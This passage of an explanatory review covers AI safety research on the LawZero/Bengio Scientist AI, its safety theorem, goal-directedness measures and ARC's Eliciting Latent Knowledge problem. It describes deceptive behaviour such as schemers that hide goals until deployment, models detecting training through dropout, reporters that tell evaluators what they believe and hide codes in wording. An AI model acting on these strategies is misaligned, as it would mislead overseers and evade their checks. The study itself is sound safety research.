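Such a loop can still lead to a bad outcome. For example, developers might retrain a simpler predictor, one that ignores its own influence, on each round of outcomes. If it starts by predicting a 0.4 chance of a bank run, runs are rare, and the next version predicts 0.05 and stays there. If it starts at 0.6, savers panic and lose their money, and the next version predicts 0.99 and stays there. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining leads to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, and that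 the starting point determines which one. They regard this as safer than optimising for the best score, because nothing searches for the most predictable future.

Conditional forecasts do better under retraining. Boeken and colleagues show that with suitable scoring they can be both correct and stable, so retraining leaves them unchanged. New records could even help with the weakest point of LawZero's predictor, since they show how people responded to its published forecasts. But they would contain little evidence about forecasts that the scaffold never publishes. For example, if it always publishes 0.05, nobody learns whether 0.99 would have caused a run.

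Selection between versions is harder to prevent. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers from using deployment outcomes to select future predictors, but this rule doesn't apply to customers. Banks and newspapers will compare the track records of rival forecasting systems, and a system whose forecasts make events more predictable will tend to have the better record. If companies then copy the most successful product, they reintroduce the reward that each kept out of its own training. One partial protection would be to judge track records only on events that forecasts can't influence, such as the weather.

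## Whether training can still produce a predictor with goals

If training ignores the consequences of a predictor's outputs, it does not reward the predictor for influencing the world, but the predictor may still do so. Training starts from random parameters and stops before the predictor is perfect, so the remaining errors could happen to push events in a particular direction. Training could also produce a predictor with a goal, because the computations used to pursue goals are useful for prediction.

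LawZero says it aims to build a system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own". The formal argument in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues supports a weaker claim, that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor whose hidden errors would cause certain kinds of serious harm.

### Why serious harm would take many coordinated errors

In a 2025 talk, Bengio suggested measuring a system's agency by how unlikely its results would be if it acted at random. Suppose that in the board game Go, one move in a hundred is good enough against a competent opponent, and winning takes a hundred such moves. A player who moves at random will win with probability

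0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰

Finding the winning strategy by chance is about as likely as correctly guessing 664 coin tosses in a row, so the strategy scores about 664 bits. Bengio argues that a predictor would need similar precision to bias its answers so that people gave it more power, which would make such predictors an exponentially small share of all possible ones.

The 2026 paper applies this reasoning to a predictor with a guardrail. Developers specify a harmful event, H, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for an estimate of how much the release would raise the odds of H compared with withholding it. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold. A predictor could therefore bring about H only by repeatedly underestimating the danger of its own answers.

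Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. If harming each user takes 100 replies that the guardrail should have blocked, the predictor must wrongly clear 10,000 replies for H to occur. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

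The argument does not cover disasters that one ordinary mistake could cause, such as wrongly approving an order for dangerous DNA. These disasters require no coordination, so predictors capable of causing them could be common.

### The safety theorem

The training loss measures how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal Bayesian posterior, and is zero only if they match exactly. Bengio and colleagues divide the range of possible losses into narrow, equal intervals. A **loss band** is the set of all predictors whose loss falls within one interval. Its members are about equally accurate overall but can make different mistakes.

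They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Raising the chance of H from 0.1% to 1% adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, so it would exceed a limit of 1.

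The theorem has two factors:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band at the start of training, when the network's numbers are still random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band.

Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training,

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof bounds the share of dangerous predictors in each loss band. Before training, that share was at most R_shell, and at any step training has multiplied it by at most C_bad, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell. Since the predictor is always in some band, the probability that it is dangerous is an average of these shares, which cannot exceed the same product.

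Bengio and colleagues give no values for the two factors, which they say are not directly computable in practice. Some invented values show how the bound behaves:

| R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1 | 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁻¹² | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹² | 1 |

In the last row, training can enrich dangerous predictors by a factor of 10¹². The bound is then useless because it is at least 1, and no probability can exceed 1.

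The theorem is meant for the imperfect predictors that training produces before it converges, which include any that developers could deploy. With unlimited computing power, developers would not need the theorem, because the predictor would converge on the ideal posterior and the system would be safe as long as the guardrail works with that posterior.

### What the conclusion rests on

The theorem is simple algebra, so the case for safety depends on whether the two factors are small. A small R_shell is not enough, because training can produce behavior that would be extremely unlikely by chance. Random guessing would answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions all correctly with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, but training can find networks that answer them all correctly because it rewards correct answers.

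The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes a similar point with a parody. It counts possible networks to "prove" that they always memorise their training data and never generalise, which is false. The essay criticises Joe Carlsmith's argument that we should expect training to produce "schemers", models that behave well in training for the sake of some later goal. Carlsmith reasons that far more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour. LawZero's count leads to the opposite conclusion because it counts patterns of answers instead of goals.

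The theorem avoids the parody's mistake by comparing only predictors with similar losses and by accounting for training's biases in a separate factor, C_bad. But it formally requires only that C_bad be finite, so C_bad could be as large as 10¹². The argument that it is small relies on consequence-invariance, the rule that nothing in training depends on what the predictor's answers would cause. Under this rule, training can favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental link between danger and something training does respond to, such as how steeply the loss changes. This argument is plausible, but it does not quantify how much such a link could increase C_bad.

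The chatbot figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ may also be much too low, because one network produces all 10,000 errors and they could have a common cause. Suppose a single internal rule that takes 100 bits to specify, such as "rate a reply as safe if it makes the user more dependent", would produce them all. Random numbers would match those bits with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. This is still tiny, but it is far larger than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, and it depends on the length of the rule rather than the number of errors.

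Measuring R_shell directly would be very hard. The bands that matter most contain accurate predictors, and a network with random weights almost never falls in one, so researchers could not collect a sample to see what share of those networks are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics for estimating rare states. They also propose training many networks and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, although finding none would not prove it.

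Bengio and colleagues identify a further weakness, which is that dangerous errors could be common even among accurate predictors if those errors barely affect the loss. For example, if one training question in a million concerns harm, a predictor could get every such question wrong and still have a low average loss. They therefore require training to give significant weight to the questions that the guardrail will use.

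Finally, even the ideal posterior must be safe when used with the guardrail, which checks answers one at a time. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that adds less than 0.02 to the log-odds of H. A thousand answers that each add 0.01 would all pass, but if their effects add up, they would raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds of H by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues treat safety over the whole deployment as a separate assumption that developers must check.

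### The case for inner optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the strongest reason to doubt that C_bad is small. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimizer, and it might produce a network that contains another optimizer with a different objective. The paper compares this to natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced humans who pursue many other things.

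They argue that training could favour such networks for their compactness. Storing a good response to every situation takes a lot of space, while a general search procedure and an objective may take little and also work in new situations. Gradient descent, the method of small corrections that trains neural networks, appears to be biased towards simple solutions. But searching takes time on every question, so a limit on computation favours stored rules. Developers can also supply the search in ordinary code, which reduces the benefit of the network learning its own.

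A predictor can safely contain planning machinery that it uses only to forecast what planners will do, and it can safely search internally for the most accurate answer to the current question. An internal objective about the world is dangerous because a single compact objective could coordinate all the errors that count as separate coincidences in the chatbot example.

In the most worrying case described in the 2019 paper, a model with a long-term goal answers accurately until deployment because it understands that training would change it if it revealed the goal. The Predictor's lack of memory between questions would not rule this out, since the network's weights, which stay the same from one question to the next, could store the goal.

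Such a model would need to tell training from deployment. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect and locate disturbances to their activations, the numbers they compute internally. One disturbance simulated dropout, a technique in which developers switch off parts of a network at random during training. When given examples, models also learned to distinguish simulated dropout from another kind of noise. The researchers suggest that this might give models a sign that they are in training, regardless of what they are reading.

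Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors does not matter, because an inner optimizer must still produce a coordinated pattern of false reassurances, and they argue that such patterns are rare in every loss band. They add that the optimizer would have to either reveal its planning in the Explainer's written statements, which people can audit, or depart from the ideal posterior in ways that raise the loss.

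The first reply relies on the disputed premise that coordinated errors are rare among accurate networks. They may not be rare if accurate networks tend to contain compact planners. The second reply is much weaker against an optimizer that waits than against one that acts on its goal during training, because the waiting optimizer's answers to the training questions would contain nothing to penalise. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some internal representations may never appear in the Explainer's statements. But the case for inner optimizers doesn't show that training would favour a harmful objective over simple accuracy, which is also compact and is rewarded directly. Neither argument gives a value for C_bad.

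### What the theorem leaves out

Even if both factors were tiny, the theorem would not cover misuse, honest errors, or agents that people build by adding code to the predictor. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to make even the ideal posterior steer people towards harm. And it covers only one predictor at a time, although several could cause harm together, like the two newspapers' oracles in the bank-run example.

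The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior, not by what would actually happen. If the dataset contains no evidence that a chemical is toxic, a predictor that labels it harmless agrees with the posterior and so has made no error under the theorem.

Critics also question whether a predictor without goals would be useful. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which appears to respond to the 2025 proposal, argues that the system could recommend building an agent if asked how to cure cancer. The system would not need a hidden goal to do this, so the theorem does not address it. The guardrail might withhold the recommendation, but only if the developers' definition of harm covered what the agent would do.

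The post also argues that nobody can work out causes from observation alone. If people who take a vitamin are healthier, the vitamin may help them, or healthy people may be more likely to take it. A system that can run experiments can find out which is true, but the Scientist AI only studies data. A commenter replied that the Scientist AI could assume that causes usually come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The poster answered that the result would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

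A predictor can learn causes from experiments that other people have recorded, so this objection is too strong. If a dataset includes a trial that assigned the vitamin at random, the predictor can learn from it whether the vitamin works. But people or other software would have to run any new trials, which could put the predictor at a disadvantage against systems that explore freely.

Bengio and colleagues reply that audited code around the predictor can search databases, run simulations and gather information. Any learned component that chooses these steps should be rewarded for improving the predictor's fit to its target, not for effects in the world. They leave the design of a full agent to later work.

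### Measuring whether a trained model has goals

Since nobody can calculate the theorem's factors, developers would also need to test the predictor they actually trained. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure based on how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour:

1. Testers choose an outcome that the system might favour.
2. They model how systems of every level of competence would behave if they pursued that outcome, from random to perfect.
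3. They find the model that best predicts the actual behaviour, and score how much better it does than a random guess.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the model's predictions minus that of a coin toss:

[0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2] − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

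A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because avoiding an outcome is as goal-directed as seeking it. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero.

Scores add up over many decisions, which could make the measure useful for finding subtle bias. Suppose testers collect 100 of a predictor's errors on questions where mistakes in either direction should be equally likely. If 80 of them favour an outcome the testers named in advance, the total score is about 19. That pattern is over 200 million times more likely under the best-fitting model than under random error. The testers would still have to rule out an innocent cause, such as a gap in the training data.

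MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on agents that cross a small grid to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The best-fitting goal scored 26.1 when the agents made 10% of their moves at random, 2.9 at 50%, and 0.09 at 90%. In another test, enlarging the goal from one square to four reduced the score for the official goal from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The best-fitting goal still scored 35.4, because the agent always went to the nearest squares and a narrower goal explained this better. Checking only the official goal would therefore have underestimated how goal-directed the agent was.

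Testers may also be able to detect long-term steering by watching what a system does to its immediate surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through certain nearer ones, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer ones as towards the distant one.

But a low score does not prove that a system has no goals, because the testers may have checked the wrong outcome or the wrong situations. A high score can also be meaningless. Any system that always responds the same way is perfectly "directed" towards producing its own responses, so measuring a language model against the text it writes reveals little. The method also requires an environment where testers can try out different behaviours, and it may need too much computation for large systems.

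Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something different: how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm, and the model's measuring skill should allow 17 cm. If it builds a tower of 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 of the possible 2 cm over random choice and scores 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it fully uses the skill it has, so the measure separates effort from competence.

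The researchers tested eight models in early 2025 by having them measure, arrange and stack simulated blocks. Most did not use their abilities fully, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task, even though the measurements were noisy, and most models then arranged the blocks badly. The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

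Everitt and colleagues tested only goals stated in the prompt, so their scores don't measure hidden ones. Testers could adapt their test by treating accuracy as the given goal. They might ask a predictor for the probability of each step towards a disaster, given the steps before it. If the answers are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the probability of the whole chain is 0.1. If the predictor answered 0.01 when asked directly about the whole chain, that would suggest it was not using everything it knew. The gap could also be an ordinary inconsistency, so testers would need to check whether such gaps appear mainly on questions about harm.

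A model can be drawn to things it wasn't asked to seek, even in a very simple task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to find its way through small grids. When a locked door blocked the route, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key. The model may have learned from text about games that keys are usually worth having.

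Behaviour alone can mislead, so Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's activations and recovered from them a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with that map.

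## Training a model to report what it knows

ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a powerful system to report honestly what it knows. Researchers usually call this problem ELK. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents and uses but does not state in its output. ARC's approach does not depend on removing the system's goals.

### The guarded diamond

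Their example is a vault that holds a diamond. A camera films the room, and the vault has too many locks, sensors and traps for a person to operate. An AI system runs them in three steps:

1. A neural network, the predictor, takes recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People rate how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to imitate their ratings.
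3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

The search may find a plan that protects the diamond, or one that lets a thief take it while the camera shows a picture of it. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The raters see a diamond, so the plan scores well. This can happen even if the system doesn't want to deceive them, because the search favours videos that look good.

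The predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has taken the real one, so it must somehow represent the photograph in front of the lens. If the raters could ask whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how it worked.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them. The owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI, and a capable enough search might still find a plan that fools every sensor. The vault stands for any system whose plans people judge by visible results, such as a factory that looks normal on camera but makes something its owners would not approve.

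### Two reporters with the same score

ARC's proposed remedy is a reporter, a component trained to answer questions from another model's internal state. In the vault example, it is a second output attached to the predictor, and it shares the computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening. The obvious way to train it is on cases that people can judge. Developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy, and people label what happened. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when the tampering is too good for people to notice.

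Training could produce either of two very different reporters. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that information into human terms. A human simulator looks at the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer. Four invented cases show the difference when someone asks whether the diamond is still in the vault:

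| Case | Truth | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm scares the thief away | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief carries the diamond past the camera | No | No | No | No |
| The thief tapes up a photograph, but one corner hangs loose | No | No | No | No |
| The thief tapes up a perfect photograph | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Developers can train on the first three cases because people label them correctly. Both reporters get all three right, so no score based on those answers can distinguish the reporters. They differ only on the perfect photograph, which is the kind of case the owner needed a reporter for.

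Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and misleading videos fool them in 10. The direct translator matches 990 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the human simulator. Astral Codex Ten points out that even one such mistake is enough to make "tell people what they think is true" fit the labels better than "tell the truth".

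Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They define an honest answer as the one that the system itself considers most probable, which may be false. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy is honest even when they mislead him. An "evaluation simulator" is their more general term for a human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person. They prove two main results:

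- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the system can learn their pattern, every system that performs optimally under all changes of circumstance is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method is indifferent between systems that perform equally well.

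Random errors in feedback do less harm than systematic ones, because a system can't learn to copy them. The result about perfect feedback matters more, since it means that careful labelling cannot guarantee honesty. However, it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong, and it assumes that the training method has no preference between solutions that score equally well. Real training methods do have preferences, for example for simple solutions, and the theorem wouldn't apply to a method that preferred honest reporters. Two approaches to getting a direct translator therefore remain open, and ARC tried both. One is to find training cases that a human simulator gets wrong, and the other is to find a reason why training should prefer the translator when the scores are equal.

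### Proposing strategies and breaking them

ARC tests ideas on paper, in a game between a "builder" and a "breaker":

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
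5. The builder argues that the breaker's case is inconsistent or that training would avoid the bad reporter. If the argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new case. If it fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

A breaker's case only has to be possible, not likely. But in that case, the model must understand the question and give a plainly wrong answer, knowing that it is wrong.

The standard case assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables joined by arrows that show how the variables depend on each other. One variable might be whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on a wire. Real neural networks are messier, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason why that would make honesty easier to train.

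They require a strategy to work even in the worst case because a method that works on present systems might fail soon after systems surpass people, with little warning. Working on paper is also fast, since they can reject many strategies in the time it would take to implement one. However, a counterexample shows only that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, and the strategy might still work well on every network that anyone actually trains.

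### Better human labels

One way to catch a human simulator is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then record what really happened. If the operator swaps the diamond for a fake and no observer notices, the operator still labels the diamond as missing, so a reporter that imitates the observers is marked wrong.

The breaker responds with a better simulator. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of three and uses one, while an observer thinks of three others, checks for them and finds nothing. A reporter that simulated an observer patient enough to check all 100 would get every label right. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows, such as an unfamiliar effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

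The builder can try to teach people that physics. AI assistants could run experiments and explain the results, and the operator could use what they learned to plan harder attacks and label them. Even if the assistants are honest, the breaker can object that people may need far more resources to learn the physics than the predictor did, because the predictor learned by gradient descent and people learn through arguments and experiments. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold could take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. ARC wants a method that adds only a little to the resources needed to train the original system. Within that limit, people might never catch up with the predictor.

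In a more speculative proposal, imitative generalization, a program doesn't explain anything to people but searches directly for the changes to their picture of the world that would let them predict the videos best. People then adopt the new picture and use it to label cases. The breaker objects that the picture that predicts best may not include the concept of a diamond.

### When the model's concepts are not human ones

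An ontology is the set of concepts used to describe the world. An ontology mismatch occurs when the model's concepts do not correspond closely to human ones. Some mismatches are mild. If the predictor records what is at every position in space, a reporter can find the diamond by checking the positions inside the vault. The reporter also has to recognise which arrangements of atoms make up a diamond if the predictor only represents atoms.

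Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which a model's internal variables don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. They noted in 2021 that large language models already contained some structures researchers could recognise and many they could not. Such a model might predict people's words very well, but nobody could tell whether its answers reflected what it represented as true or only what a person would say.

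Some questions have clear answers even when a model's concepts differ from people's. Suppose a model represents the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. Someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one, and the owner asks why it looks the same as before. "Because nothing has happened to it" would still be clearly wrong. Other questions have no clear answer. For example, people who think that bad air causes flu might ask whether there was bad air at a party where ten guests fell ill from a virus. ARC sets such questions aside and asks only for straightforward answers to questions that people already understand. It suspects that these answers would be enough for safety, because people mainly need to know that nobody has faked the evidence of their own well-being.

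Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system use the same variables, so no translation is needed. Their impossibility result is more worrying because it holds even in this case.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center advised outside researchers that better data alone would probably not solve the problem. The center expected a solution to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers, an idea that experiments with probes also explore. Several strategies therefore score a reporter partly on how it works.

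The simplest approach penalises complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator only needs a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. If the model of human reasoning takes 1,000 pages to write down and the dictionary takes 100, a penalty on length favours the direct translator. But as predictors become larger and their concepts less like human ones, the dictionary grows while the model of human reasoning stays the same length. For a predictor that represents only physical fields, the dictionary would have to define atoms in terms of fields, then molecules, then people. If that took 5,000 pages, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

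Penalising computation time looks more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so a direct translator can look up the result, while a human simulator has to reason from the video as a person would. But the predictor's size can reverse this comparison too. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and an answer depends on many of them, even a quick look at each takes a long time in total, while simulating a person takes no longer than before.

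The time penalty could still work if the training questions required very hard reasoning from a human simulator. But the hardest puzzles may be too hard for both reporters. For example, the predictor might be no better than a person at reading an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage, and they found this approach much more promising than the earlier ones.

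A variant penalises reporters for using results that the predictor computes late. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, while the human simulator has to wait for the end of the video, in case the fake picture tears and reveals the theft. In the counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera perfectly, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can already compute what people will believe, but not yet whether the theft will take place, so a human simulator can answer sooner.

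Another proposal tests whether the reporter reads the predictor by attaching it to other predictors that represent the world differently. A direct translator should then produce gibberish, while a human simulator needs only the predicted video and will keep answering as before. Astral Codex Ten compares the test to giving a Chinese translator a recording in Klingon, because someone who translates that just as fluently was probably making up the Chinese too. The breaker responds with a bad reporter that first checks whether it is attached to the original predictor, and outputs nonsense to pass the test if it is not. This check takes little extra code if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms under a few simple laws would.

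Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many cases. For example, two plans might differ only in how firmly the thief sticks down the photograph. If the reporter reports a theft when a corner of the photograph hangs loose but not when it lies flat, people may suspect that the reporter describes only what they can see. A dishonest reporter has to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of possible comparisons, and the easiest way to do that might be to answer honestly.

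The breaker responds with a reporter that works out which set of answers would pass every check people can make, instead of imitating people's impressions of each case. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false set of answers would always pass, since otherwise the checks alone could establish the truth. Finding such a set may also take little computation, because the checks depend on what people know and not on the size of the predictor. They stress that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some check might still make lying require too much computation.

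### The 2022 prizes

ARC invited outside proposals in January and February 2022. To earn at least $5,000, a proposal had to survive every counterexample published so far. ARC offered up to $50,000 for an especially promising idea that was new to it. It had already given $11,000 in retroactive prizes to four people, including David Dalrymple, who later led the Safeguarded AI programme.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded $274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the top award. Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC had a counterexample for every main family of proposals, including those that won prizes.

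The most common idea among the winners was to train a reporter that is useful to another AI system. A human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same, but a direct translator distinguishes a safe diamond from a perfect photograph of one, so its answers carry more information about the predictor's internal state. Developers could train a second AI to guess that state from the reporter's answers and reward the reporter when the guesses are good.

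This improves on rewarding varied answers, which a reporter could achieve by answering at random. But a reporter can also help the second AI by hiding a code in its wording. "The diamond is safe" and "the diamond's safe" mean the same to a person, but the choice between them can carry one bit of information. Twenty such choices can distinguish about a million messages. Developers can block this code by allowing only "yes" or "no" and by requiring the answers to be consistent with one another.

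These limits don't rule out a subtler code, in which the reporter describes a world that fits the video but encodes its message in details nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon or anything off camera. Developers can exclude irrelevant questions, but tampering always leaves some relevant facts that the video does not settle, including whether anyone tampered. The reporter could then answer that question to suit its code. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that such codes may be too hard to compute in general, and it gave prizes to proposals that would fail only if the reporter could compute them.

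The other winning families had more specific weaknesses:

| Proposal | Why it might favour a direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Require small changes in the world to cause small changes in answers | As a thief raises a fake screen faster and faster, a human simulator's answer flips once the movement fits between two frames | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change with a large effect |
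| Limit how many of the predictor's activations the reporter uses | A translator needs the facts about the diamond, while a simulator needs the whole video | Fewer activations may be enough to tell what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state until nobody can reconstruct the video | A simulator loses the picture it reasons from | The shortest summary may itself describe the world as people would see it |
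| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A small update to an honest reporter may be easier than a switch to simulation | A predictor may adopt a completely new way of predicting, which simulation covers more cheaply |
| Change the predictor's state to match a different answer, then check what follows | A false account should lead to implausible consequences | The reporter may read the change as a coded instruction and invent plausible consequences |

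Christiano had estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The contest produced no such solution, though the counterexamples to its best entries needed stronger assumptions than earlier counterexamples had. ARC later studied failures too rare for testing to find.

### A model that may withhold but does not mislead

A full solution to ELK would make a model report everything it knows that bears on a question. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) proposes a weaker target, in which the predictor can leave out some of what it knows, but people can trust it when it is confident.

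Under this one-sided form of honesty, the predictor acts as a classifier with three answers. It answers "true" if it gives a statement a probability close to 1, "false" if the probability is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. Bengio argues that a predictor trained on contextualized data, in which every statement is meant to be true, will learn to recognise what follows from known facts. At worst, he argues, it will confirm only what people could have deduced themselves and answer "unknown" to the rest.

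Bengio and colleagues later made this target precise. Let Q be the probability that the predictor gives a statement and P the ideal Bayesian posterior. For a chosen tolerance ρ, a failure is a case where

Q > 1 − ρ/2 but P < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 but P > ρ

In words, the predictor is confident and the posterior clearly is not. Suppose ρ is 0.1, and the vault's owner carries out a plan only if the predictor answers "true" to the statement that the diamond will be safe:

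| Q | P | Predictor's answer | Failure? | Does the plan go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.96 | True | No | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | False | No | No |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | Unknown | No | No |
| 0.97 | 0.02 | True | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, the predictor may know about the photograph and not report it, but the diamond stays safe because the owner treats "unknown" as a reason not to act. This safety comes at the expense of usefulness, since a predictor that answered 0.5 to everything would always pass this test without helping anyone.

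Bengio and colleagues prove that failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, but the guarantee depends on their assumption that gaps of more than ρ/2 between Q and P become vanishingly rare. The result follows directly from this assumption because every failure requires such a gap.

It also covers only the share of questions that go wrong, so individual answers can still be wrong. If one answer in 100,000 is a confident mistake and the vault's search program checks a million plans, about ten dangerous plans will look safe. The program then picks the plan that looks best, which could easily be one of those ten. Bengio recognises that agents might exploit a predictor's errors this way, and says developers will have to design the agents not to.

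Most questions about harm concern uncertain events. If the posterior probability of a theft tonight is 0.3, neither "true" nor "false" is the right answer, and "unknown" gives little information. Bengio proposes asking about the probability itself. The statement "The probability of a theft is between 0.25 and 0.35" is either true or false, because the data and the prior beliefs determine the posterior, even if nobody has enough computing power to calculate it. The predictor can be confident of this statement and still be uncertain about the theft.

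Users also need a margin for the predictor's error. If its estimates are within δ of the posterior, an estimate between *l* + δ and *h* − δ means the posterior is between *l* and *h*. With a δ of 0.02, an owner who accepts a risk of up to 5% should run a plan only if the estimate is below 3%. Choosing δ is difficult because measuring the error exactly would require the posterior, which nobody can compute.

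### Whether the weaker target escapes the human simulator

When a human simulator is shown the perfect photograph, it gives a probability of 0.97 that the diamond is safe, because a person watching would be almost sure. This is the failure in the last row of the table, the one that the weaker target is supposed to exclude. Letting the simulator answer "unknown" does not solve ARC's problem, because it does not withhold anything. Asking for intervals does not solve it either, because a predictor that takes "the diamond is safe" to mean "people will believe that the diamond is safe" can give an accurate interval for the wrong event.

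ARC's reporter learns from human judgements, so a rule that predicts those judgements fits its data perfectly. LawZero's defence is to train on contextualized data, which distinguish a guard's statement that the diamond was safe from whether it was safe. A laboratory measurement showing that the stone is glass would then count against a predictor that treats the statement as equivalent to the fact.

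Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems such as the Scientist AI. The results apply imperfectly, because the theorems concern an evaluator who scores answers, and nobody scores the Predictor's answers about hidden facts. LawZero's training objective also has a single best solution, the ideal posterior, so in theory an honest predictor and a simulator would not do equally well on it.

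In practice, developers can only approach that posterior by training the predictor to give answers that fit the records and one another. For facts that no record settles, this only checks consistency, and ARC's breaker has already described a reporter that passes such checks with consistent but false answers. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour the literal meaning because it gives the shorter explanation. In ARC's counterexample to complexity penalties, the literal meaning gives the longer one, because it takes more to describe how to translate an alien model of the world than how to model people.

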